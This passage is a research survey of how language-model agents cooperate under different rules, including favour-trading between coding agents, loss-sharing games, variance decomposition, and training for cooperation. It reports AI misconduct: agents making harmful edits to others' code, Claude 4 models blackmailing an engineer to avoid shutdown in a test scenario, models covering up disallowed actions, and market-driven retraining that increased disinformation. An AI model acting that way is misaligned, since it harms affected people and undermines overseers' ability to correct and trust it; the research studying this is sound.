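| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 75% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% | 89% |

Claude did the fewest favours in the artificial projects and the most in the real ones. This may be partly because an owner in CooperBench could approve a change its colleague had already written, which takes less effort than making the change itself.

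Agents often seem to do each other favours even without a shared history. When Choudhury and colleagues followed GPT-6 Luna over a series of tasks, favours rose from 65% of runs on the first task without a reviewer to 85–95% from the fourth onwards, which could mean that the two agents developed a custom together. In a separate comparison on CooperBench, remembering earlier tasks raised Gemini's rate of favours from 71% to 88%, but GPT's fell slightly and DeepSeek's barely changed.

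The agents seemed to learn from the reviewer and to apply what they had learned after the reviewer left. Every FavorBench run began with two tasks on which the reviewer was present. In some runs, these tasks included harmful changes, which the reviewer rejected. Over the next ten tasks, with the reviewer gone, the harmful share of GPT's favours was 25% instead of 50%, and Gemini's was 43% instead of 75%. The agents may have adopted the reviewer's concern for other teams, or they may only have learned which kinds of edit break things.

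Choudhury and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Luna agents explicit norms. When told to send requests only to the reviewer, the agents stopped sending them directly to each other, but favours fell only from 86% of tasks to 61% because owners kept acting on messages they could see. Removing the shared channel reduced favours to 20%. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended favours, so a rule for the helper worked much better than a rule for the agent asking for help.

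The agents also did fewer favours when they had fewer turns. Favours fell from 86% with 15 turns for each task to 43% with 8, and disappeared with 4. An explicit instruction to help brought them back to 87% even with 4 turns, so the agents had been able to help but had put their own work first. Feedback looks more promising than a ban for preventing harm without losing the help. When agents learned which earlier edit had broken another team's service, the harmful share of favours fell from 44% to 21%, while favours became more common.

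### Roles and moral framing

The characters in Emergence World also had roles that specified how they should behave, and a role can outweigh an agent's incentives. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent chose either an environmentally friendly action or a harmful one, such as clean or polluting production. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs were such that all four choosing the harmful action was an equilibrium, but all four choosing the friendly one was not.

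When the prompts described each character's motives, the agents almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see the full payoff table. When they saw the table without those descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B reached the harmful equilibrium in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama and Mistral models never reached it under any condition.

Some agents may still have followed their incentives, because the harmful equilibrium requires all four agents to choose the harmful action. One activist who campaigns can prevent it, even if the industrialist pollutes every time. If each agent independently followed the payoffs 80% of the time, all four would do so in only 41% of runs. Seeing the payoffs also did not simply make Qwen more rational. In the 41 scenarios where the friendly actions formed the equilibrium, Qwen2.5-32B, playing without character descriptions, reached an equilibrium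 in 96% of runs when the payoffs were hidden and 17% when they were visible.

Moral framing changes what an action means without changing its payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) embedded the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in stories where the more profitable choice was also wrong, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Models differed substantially in how often they acted morally and in how consistent they were across games and stories.

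Their behaviour also varied with how the opponent behaved and whether their own survival was at risk. Kade faced both pressures in the mixed town, where a neighbour kept burning its home and seven of the ten agents eventually died. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, so Kade may have stolen them as much because it was in danger as because others set a bad example.

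## How much depends on the model and how much on the rules?

An experimenter who tests several models under several sets of rules can measure how much of the variation in behaviour is associated with the choice of model and how much with the choice of rules. But nobody can divide Kade's thefts into a part due to the model and a part due to the town.

Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the rules requires testing every model under every set of rules, which statisticians call a crossed design. When *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* compared models without a manager, it used only one set of rules, so all of the variation in cooperation had to be attributed to the model. If it had instead tested one model under six sets of rules, all of the variation would have been attributed to the rules. *CoopEval* and Chupilkin's market experiment both used crossed designs.

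### Dividing up the variation

Suppose two models play a game with and without public records, and cooperate at these rates:

| | No records | Records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Each of the four rates is a sum of four parts:

outcome = overall mean + model effect + regime effect + interaction effect

The overall mean cooperation rate is 60%. Model A averages 70%, so its effect is +10 points, and the regime without records averages 40%, so its effect is −20 points. Adding both effects to the mean gives 50%, but model A cooperated 60% of the time without records. The remaining +10 points are the interaction effect for that combination.

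To get each one's share of the variation, we square the effects and add up the squares over the four combinations. The model effects are all 10 or −10, which gives 4 × 100 = 400. The regime effects give 4 × 400 = 1,600, and the interaction effects give 400. The total of 2,400 equals the sum of the squared distances between the four rates and 60. The model accounts for 17% of the variation, the regime for 67% and the interaction for 17%.

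The regime's share would be 100% if the regime alone fixed behaviour, and the model's share would be 100% if each model behaved the same way under every regime. We can't tell from the shares whether a model's response profile is stable, because a large interaction can come from models with steady but different profiles, like the children with different if–then patterns, or from models that behave erratically. With only one number for each combination of model and regime, the interaction share also includes chance variation.

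### Five rules for sharing a loss

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, used a crossed design to study rules about who bears the loss when a group of agents fails. Three agents running on the same model have 12 units of resources between them and up to three rounds to pay enough into a common fund. If the fund reaches a threshold, everyone still in the game survives. If it is still short after the last round, everyone left is eliminated, which stands for something like a shutdown. The rules differ in what happens when the fund is short after an earlier round:

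- All-or-nothing: nobody leaves before the end.
- Random: the game eliminates one agent at random.
- Vote: the agents vote on whom to eliminate.
- Poorest: the agent with the least left goes.
- Richest: the agent with the most left goes.

Chen tried 19 ways of distributing the resources and 12 thresholds, which makes 228 contexts, with seven models and 33,924 games in all. The agents could always afford the threshold, so nobody ever had to be eliminated. The table shows the percentage of agents eliminated:

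| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 22.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 34.4 |
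| Average | 9.1 | 18.9 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 | 25.7 |

Changing only the rule shifted a model's losses by anywhere from 22 percentage points (GPT-4.1 nano) to 58 (Claude Haiku 4.5). Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four other models.

The rules fail in different ways. Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units, the threshold is 10, and the poorest agent is eliminated after a failed round. If the agent with 6 contributes everything while the others wait, it becomes the poorest and is eliminated. If nobody contributes, the agent with 1 is eliminated, and the other two can still reach the threshold with their 11 units. Waiting is therefore safe for the two richer agents, although they could have saved everyone by contributing immediately.

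When the rule eliminates the richest agent, an agent can escape by contributing just enough to make someone else the richest. GPT-4.1 mini agents often reasoned this way, and the fund fell just short of the threshold. The eliminated agent then took its remaining resources with it, and the survivors still had enough to reach the threshold in only 33% of these games, compared with 96% when the rule eliminated the poorest agent.

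Chen did not split the variation into shares, but anyone can calculate them from the averages in the table. Take GPT-5.1 under the vote. The overall mean is 25.7, the model effect is +23.7 and the rule effect is +7.0, which together predict losses of about 56%. The actual figure was 76%, so the interaction effect is about +20. Squaring the effects and adding them up over all 35 combinations, with losses as fractions rather than percentages, gives these results:

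| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.506 | 38% |
| Rule | 0.359 | 27% |
| Interaction | 0.451 | 34% |
| Total | 1.316 | 100% |

Each of the 35 averages comes from nearly a thousand games, so chance explains very little of the interaction. But the model's share may be exaggerated because every model played with copies of itself.

### What agents know about a rule

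Chen also tested the effect of a single sentence in the prompt. GPT-5.1 agents played a one-round version of the game in 17 contexts under the poorest rule. When the prompt said that the poorest agent would be eliminated, an agent was eliminated in 81% of games. When the prompt omitted that sentence but the program still applied the rule, an agent was eliminated in 22% of games, and the agents' contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the threshold.

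Chen concludes that naming the victim drives the targeting, since the payoffs were identical. But the agents knew different things about those payoffs. A richer agent that has read the rule knows it can safely wait, while one that hasn't may think it could be the next victim. Even an agent that simply calculated its chances would contribute more if it hadn't read the rule.

Chen's other results fit this explanation. In three-round games without the sentence, many agents worked out the rule from the first elimination, and the poorest agent had been eliminated by the end of 65% of games. Replacing the dramatic wording with neutral wording that carried the same information made almost no difference. A clearer test would give the agents the rule as a formula that identifies the victim without using the word "poorest".

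The sentence's large effect is enough to show that agents can respond differently to two versions of a rule, even when a program enforces both identically. The share of variation attributed to a rule therefore depends partly on how the experimenter words it.

### Leaving out a model

The shares in Chen's experiment depend heavily on two of the seven models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which were the only ones that lost agents under the all-or-nothing rule. Without them, the model accounts for 26% of the variation, the rule for 59% and the interaction for 15%. The rule then appears to matter more than twice as much as the model, even though the behaviour of the other five models is unchanged.

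Chupilkin's markets are an even clearer case. With all four models included, the choice of model accounts for 22% of the variation in the share of possible gains that traders achieved, the market rules for 32%, and the interaction between the two for 46%. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are 33%, 59% and 8%. The other three models differed in how well they traded, but they did better and worse in much the same markets. Almost all of the interaction came from Gemini, which did well in bilateral bargaining and badly in the double auction.

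*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a similar shift in simulated online discussions. The model accounted for 10% of the variation in one measure of agents' commenting when each discussion mixed two models, and for 32% when it mixed four. The agents' assigned personas accounted for 9% with two models and 6% with four. The four-model discussions also used a different set of models, which may explain part of the change.

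### Does governance matter more than the model?

A choice of models can decide a paper's main conclusion. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had agents play government bodies such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank. They used three forms of government, which they labelled communist, socialist and federal, although none was meant to represent a real country. Another language model then read the transcripts in segments and looked for corruption. A run counted as a "governance failure" if at least one segment contained sufficiently serious corruption. The table shows how often this happened:

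| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that governance matters more than the model among models "operating below saturation", meaning those that do not already fail almost every time. The shares, again calculated from the published table, depend on which models that includes:

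| Models included | Model | Governance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 63% | 13% | 25% |
| The four that did not always fail | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 73% | 14% |

The claim holds for GPT-5-mini and Claude. But the paper also describes some of the Qwen models as below saturation, and adding just the two that did not always fail makes the model's share twice that of governance. Selecting models by their scores also favours the claim, because a model qualifies only if it has room to respond to a change of government.

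The split also depends on the measure. Vedanta and Kumaraguru also counted runs with severe cases of core types of corruption, such as bribery and theft. On that measure, the model accounts for 81% of the variation across all six models and governance for 6%.

They suggest that governance makes little difference once models are capable enough, because the larger Qwen models failed more often than the smallest one. This is doubtful as a general rule, since GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more capable than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and failed less often.

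A measure with a ceiling can also create an interaction between model and governance. Suppose a better form of government halves the number of corrupt acts for every model, and that these acts occur independently. For a model that averages one corrupt act per run, the share of runs with at least one falls from 63% to 39%. For a model that averages ten, it falls from almost 100% to 99%. Judged by this share, governance seems to work on only one model, though its proportional effect on both is the same. Counting the corrupt acts in each run would avoid this problem.

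Each combination had only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's failure rate under the federal government was 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. If we compare only GPT-5-mini and Claude, we would expect chance to produce about half as much interaction as the table shows. The three governments also differed in several ways at once, including the number of agents (21 to 28), so even where governance clearly mattered, we can't tell which part of it was responsible.

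### A change that should make no difference

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the payoffs, which a player should ignore. Five models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10.

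The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves every comparison between outcomes unchanged, like switching from dollars to cents. They also wrote the prompts in five languages and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

Every model's behaviour changed with the scale of the penalties. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at the smallest scale and 91% when the original penalties were doubled. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with rates between 37% and 45%. Han and colleagues calculated these shares of the variation:

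| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Model and scale interaction | 17.9% |
| Model and language interaction | 17.0% |
| Scale | 5.8% |
| Language and scale interaction | 3.6% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

Scale alone explains little of the variation in cooperation because it often moved the models in opposite directions. Each model's cooperation rate differed by an average of 25 points between the scales where it cooperated least and most, but the average across all five models differed by only 15. Without Grok, the share explained by scale drops to 0.9%, although each of the other four models still responded to it. A small regime effect can therefore mean that the regime has little effect on any model, or that it has large effects on several models in different directions. The interaction between model and regime shows which is the case.

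The model's 45% share also depends on the experiment including several languages. If we average over the languages first, the model accounts for 66% of the remaining variation. Part of the interaction with language may come from a mistake in the prompts, since the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told agents to maximise their reward.

Telling the models to be cooperative or selfish sometimes had the opposite effect. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen did so at every scale, cooperating about 80% of the time as a selfish agent and 7% as a cooperative one. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the story leaves it unclear whom to cooperate with. A suspect who cooperates with the police betrays a partner, which counts as defecting in this game. Some of the variation that the decomposition attributes to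 the model may therefore reflect how the model interprets the story rather than how willing it is to help a partner.

These results count against the claim that models have stable response profiles, since a stable profile should not change with the units. Grok's cooperation rate at one scale poorly predicted its rate at another. Claude's overall rate was more stable, but its response to the cooperative and selfish instructions reversed between the smallest scales and the larger ones.

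### Why shares of variation are not shares of the cause

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article by the biologist Richard Lewontin (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), makes the best-known objection to reading such shares as causes. It discusses genes and environments, but the argument applies equally to models and regimes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks separately, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. An agent's behaviour under a regime is like the second wall, because it requires both the model and the regime.

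Researchers avoid this problem by asking about differences between cases instead of single cases. Lewontin replies that the answer then describes only the mixture of cases they studied. Genes may account for all the variation in a trait in one population, yet a simple change in the environment could transform the trait in everyone, which is how inherited metabolic disorders can be treated. Similarly, the model might account for nearly all the variation in an experiment because the experimenter never tried a regime, such as a binding contract, that would have changed every model's behaviour.

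A factor's share of the variation is the average amount that would disappear if that factor were held constant, though it is often read as the amount that would disappear whichever value were chosen. In Chen's experiment, the rule accounts for 27% of the variation, so an average of 73% would remain across the five rules if everyone used the same one. If everyone used the random rule, 23% of the original variation would remain. Under the vote, the variation would rise to 125% of the original, because the models' results vary more under that rule than all 35 results do together. A regulator who imposed one rule to make agents more alike could therefore increase the differences between them.

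*Diversity and its causes* discusses which mixture of cases such an analysis should use. A researcher could count every genotype and environment equally, or weight them by how common they are. Crossed experiments with AI usually count every model and every rule once. In a marketplace where nine agents in ten run on the same model, the shares of variation due to the model and to the rules would be different, and they would change again when many owners upgraded.

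Freese (2006) writes in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* that researchers still underappreciated several of Lewontin's points three decades later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology agree that these shares tell us little about causes, but a few defend them. Part of the disagreement is about how large interactions are in practice. Lewontin accepts that the analysis describes causes when there is no interaction, because changing the environment then has the same effect on every genotype. He argues that such cases are rare and that studies of a narrow range of environments tend to underestimate interactions.

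His objection is to the shares of variation and doesn't undermine the experiments. Chen kept the model the same and changed only the rule, so changing the rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's losses from 0% to 58%, whatever the rule's share of the variation across all seven models.

Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which lists how one genotype turns out in each of several environments. A response profile is the same thing for a model. Norms of reaction for complex human traits are impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same person in many environments. A model is much easier to study because an experimenter can run identical copies under as many regimes as time and money allow.

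### Predicting behaviour under an untested rule

An owner usually wants to know how one agent will behave under rules it has not faced. Suppose the owner of a Gemini 3 Pro agent has seen it under four of Chen's rules but not under the fifth, which eliminates the richest agent. Under those four rules, its groups lost an average of 31% of their agents. The other six models lost 13 percentage points more under the fifth rule than under the other four, so a reasonable forecast is that Gemini's groups would lose 44% of their agents under it, but they lost 9%.

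This is one of the worst cases, but we can make the same kind of forecast for every combination in Chen's table, hiding the true figure each time. The next table shows the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error):

| What the forecast uses | All seven models | The five models with no losses under all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all other results | 20.0 | 16.8 |
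| The model's results under other rules | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| Other models' results under this rule | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| Both the model and the rule | 16.6 | 9.8 |

With all seven models, the error in predicting how a model behaves under a rule falls only from 20 points to about 17 when we know how it behaved under four other rules and how the six other models behaved under the same rule. The improvement is small because the interaction between model and rule is large, and neither average can predict it. Among the five more similar models, where the interaction is small, the same information reduces the error from 17 points to 10.

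If a rule is entirely new, no other model has been tested under it, and the owner has only the agent's own record under other rules. In Chen's experiment, that record was almost useless. For the five similar models, forecasts based on it were slightly less accurate than using the average of all the other results. Trying the new rule on a few similar models would have helped more, and trying it on the agent itself would have been better still.

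Even with a good description of the rules, an owner would have to test an agent to know whether a change of rule would help or harm it. Chen describes rules by their features, as Mischel and Shoda did with situations. These features are how concentrated the loss is, whether the rule names a victim and whether the loss falls on the rich or the poor. The poorest and richest rules differ only in the last feature, but switching from the poorest rule to the richest reduced Gemini 3 Pro's losses from 48% to 9% and raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 19% to 42%.

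## Does trained cooperation carry over to new settings?

Nobody had trained the models in Chen's experiment for the game they played, but a developer can try to train a model to cooperate dependably. Whether the model continues to cooperate when the rules change depends on what it learned.

Suppose a developer trains the marketplace agent on thousands of jobs in which it split the fee evenly with its partner. The agent may learn a habit of offering half of any fee, or it may learn a reason, such as that partners who do equal work deserve equal pay. Both lead to the same offers on every job in the training data, so a good test needs a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. One option is to change how the situation looks while the reason still applies. For example, the partners could divide up chores instead of money, which the habit doesn't cover. Another is to remove the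 reason while the situation looks the same. If the partner has done only a tenth of the work, an agent that learned the habit will still offer half.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

Anthropic compared the two kinds of training after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Good behaviour learned in conversation had not carried over to settings where the models could act on their own.

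Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. They measured the data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
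| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the ethical reasoning by telling the model to weigh its obligations while it wrote the examples, then deleted that instruction before training on them. The AI resists temptation in both sets of examples, so the fall from 15% to 3% probably comes from the ethical reasoning.

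The advice data provides better evidence of transfer. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

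How well the advice worked depended on its quality. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

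The models may have learned a character rather than a set of reasons. Before this extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A principle against sabotage should apply under any name, so some of the original safety training was apparently tied to the Claude character.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on the company's experience rather than on one experiment. It is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt also changed behaviour only narrowly, and their experiments used older models. By the time Lindsey wrote, Claude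 models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a related method. The researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect mostly disappeared once the model had learned to reason at length. The choice of documents made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests.

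The results may vary because the same examples can be consistent with different reasons for behaving well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents explaining a different set of values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values.

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey studied economic games between agents. A model that would never blackmail anyone might still free-ride in a public goods game, where keeping its tokens doesn't break any obvious moral rule.

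### Training on games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with explicit moral rewards. Some rewards depended on the agent's actions (deontological) and others on their consequences (utilitarian). Some of the strategies the agents learned carried over to several other payoff-table games, and the training could also make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had generalised. An agent that has learned which cell of a payoff table to aim for may not have learned anything it could use when sharing a budget with others.

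*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a more demanding test. Its researchers trained models only on numerical games with no moral language, then tested them in interactive settings with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games and only when the game's complexity suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. Perhaps a model in a two-player game learns to track its partner's moves, while a model in a group has no single partner to repay and learns to consider its effect on everyone.

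More practice can also make agents worse. In Madmoun and Lahlou's (2025) *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, agents earned 27.4% less in a repeated public goods game with punishment after going through a series of increasingly complex games. Changing the rules was more effective in another game, a four-player stag hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates without enough others does badly. Cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3% when the players could send each other a single word beforehand.

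It is also hard to infer from a model's moves what it has learned from games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on examples from a payoff function that gave no weight to fairness or morality. The model still proposed even splits in the ultimatum game, which a selfish proposer might also do to avoid refusal.

### New partners in a familiar game

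An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may still be easy to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several small models with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own points. The models became greedy in all three games tested, including the prisoner's dilemma, where they had started out fairly cooperative.

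In one of the other games, Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, and the agents have to talk to find out who values the coins more. If both claim every coin, they get five each, which is worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the agent who values the coins more takes all ten, the average is 50. The roles even out over time, so both agents gain from this arrangement as long as neither cheats.

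Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of training, with these results in points per round:

| What training rewarded | Agent's score with its own kind | Agent's score with a greedy partner | Greedy partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own points, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the joint score cooperated almost perfectly with one another but went on giving to greedy partners. Advantage Alignment avoids most of this by adding a term to the credit that a move receives during training. Leaving out the discounting of distant rounds, the credit is:

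credit = own gain + β × partner's gain × own recent gains

A gain is how much better than average the agent does in comparable games, and β sets the strength of the added term. The term reinforces moves that help the agent's partner when the agent's recent gains are positive, and moves that hurt the partner when those gains are negative. The agents learned to return cooperation and to stop cooperating with partners who cheated.

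The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. The opponent ended up cooperating. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the opponent learned to exploit it. In this game, hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values the coins more. The opponent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with the claim.

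The new strategy held up against partners it had not trained with, but Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three games and did not test any agent in the other two. Two of eight training runs also produced greedy agents, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down.

### New partners and new scenarios

The Concordia contest, held in 2024, changed both the partners and the scenarios at once. It followed Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark that tested whether agents trained by reinforcement learning could cope with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for 25 teams. Every team used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and wrote code around it to handle tasks such as memory and calculation. Nobody retrained the model,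 so the contest tested whether the teams' designs carried over.

The agents played in five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. In some tests most of the group were copies of the submitted agent, and in others the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents. A cooperative agent may fail in an unfamiliar group because it doesn't recognise how the others cooperate. The final round used scenarios and partners that the teams had not seen.

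The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants said their agents had scored much better during development, so the teams may have fitted their designs to the practice scenarios. The final scenarios were still fairly similar, because the organisers made them by changing the time, place and number of players in the same five situations. But Gemma 2 9B is a weak model by 2026 standards and sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so the low scores may reflect a lack of ability more than an unwillingness to cooperate.

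### Helpful under one set of incentives

Much stronger models still change their behaviour when the incentives or the partners change. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave each of two agents a set of options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which one. An agent that did so incurred a fee, k, and gave up 0.35 points it could have earned on a task of its own.

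In a controlled version, scripted partners made sure that helping always led to success for the team. The agent then received a share α of a team reward worth 1 point. A selfish agent should help only if

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, for example, helping raises a model's own payoff only if its share is above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol helped in none of the decisions just below the threshold and all of those just above it. When helping would lower their own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped in 46.3% of decisions and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding them doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5 helped.

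Claude Fable's apparent willingness to help at any cost did not carry over from the controlled version of the game to the full version, where its partner was another agent that made its own decisions. In the full version, Claude Fable obtained information in 55.6% of cases when it was free, 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, and none when the fee was 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained it in 98.9% of cases at a fee of 0.15, reversing the two models' order from the controlled version. Helping guaranteed success in the controlled version, but in the full version success also depended on the other agent. Claude Fable may have put great weight on preventing harm but had little confidence that its help would prevent it.

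Malenfant also used an automated method to improve the agents' instructions, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. For Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents checked for each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option with the highest stated value in these games was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

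Improving the instructions on pairs of cases with identical visible text but different hidden dangers fixed the problem. No guess based on the text can be right in both cases, so agents can succeed reliably only by paying for the information and passing it on. With the improved instructions, agents kept checking for each other under all three patterns, and Muse Spark and Claude Opus succeeded almost every time. Developers who retrain a model's weights face the same problem if their training cases contain a shortcut.

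### When the market does the training

Developers have so far tried to train a disposition that withstands a change of institution. An institution can also change a model's disposition if a company retrains its agents on whatever succeeds in the market. El and Zou simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, compared two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

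The next table gives the percentage of messages with each kind of problem before and after training by the second method:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
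| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell even as the posts became more popular. In the worst case, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation almost tripled. El and Zou report this as a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

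The paper's other headline figures need more careful reading. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the election figures combine results from different models. Most of the problems also remained rare. The commercial advantage does seem real, since people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

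This process can increase deception even if nobody wants it to. Suppose that 1% of a model's pitches are deceptive and that a deceptive pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model writes two pitches and the company keeps the winner, about 1.2% of the winners will be deceptive (p² + 2p(1 − p)w, where p is 1% and w is 60%). If the retrained model deceives at that rate and the company repeats the process, about 6% of pitches will be deceptive after ten rounds.

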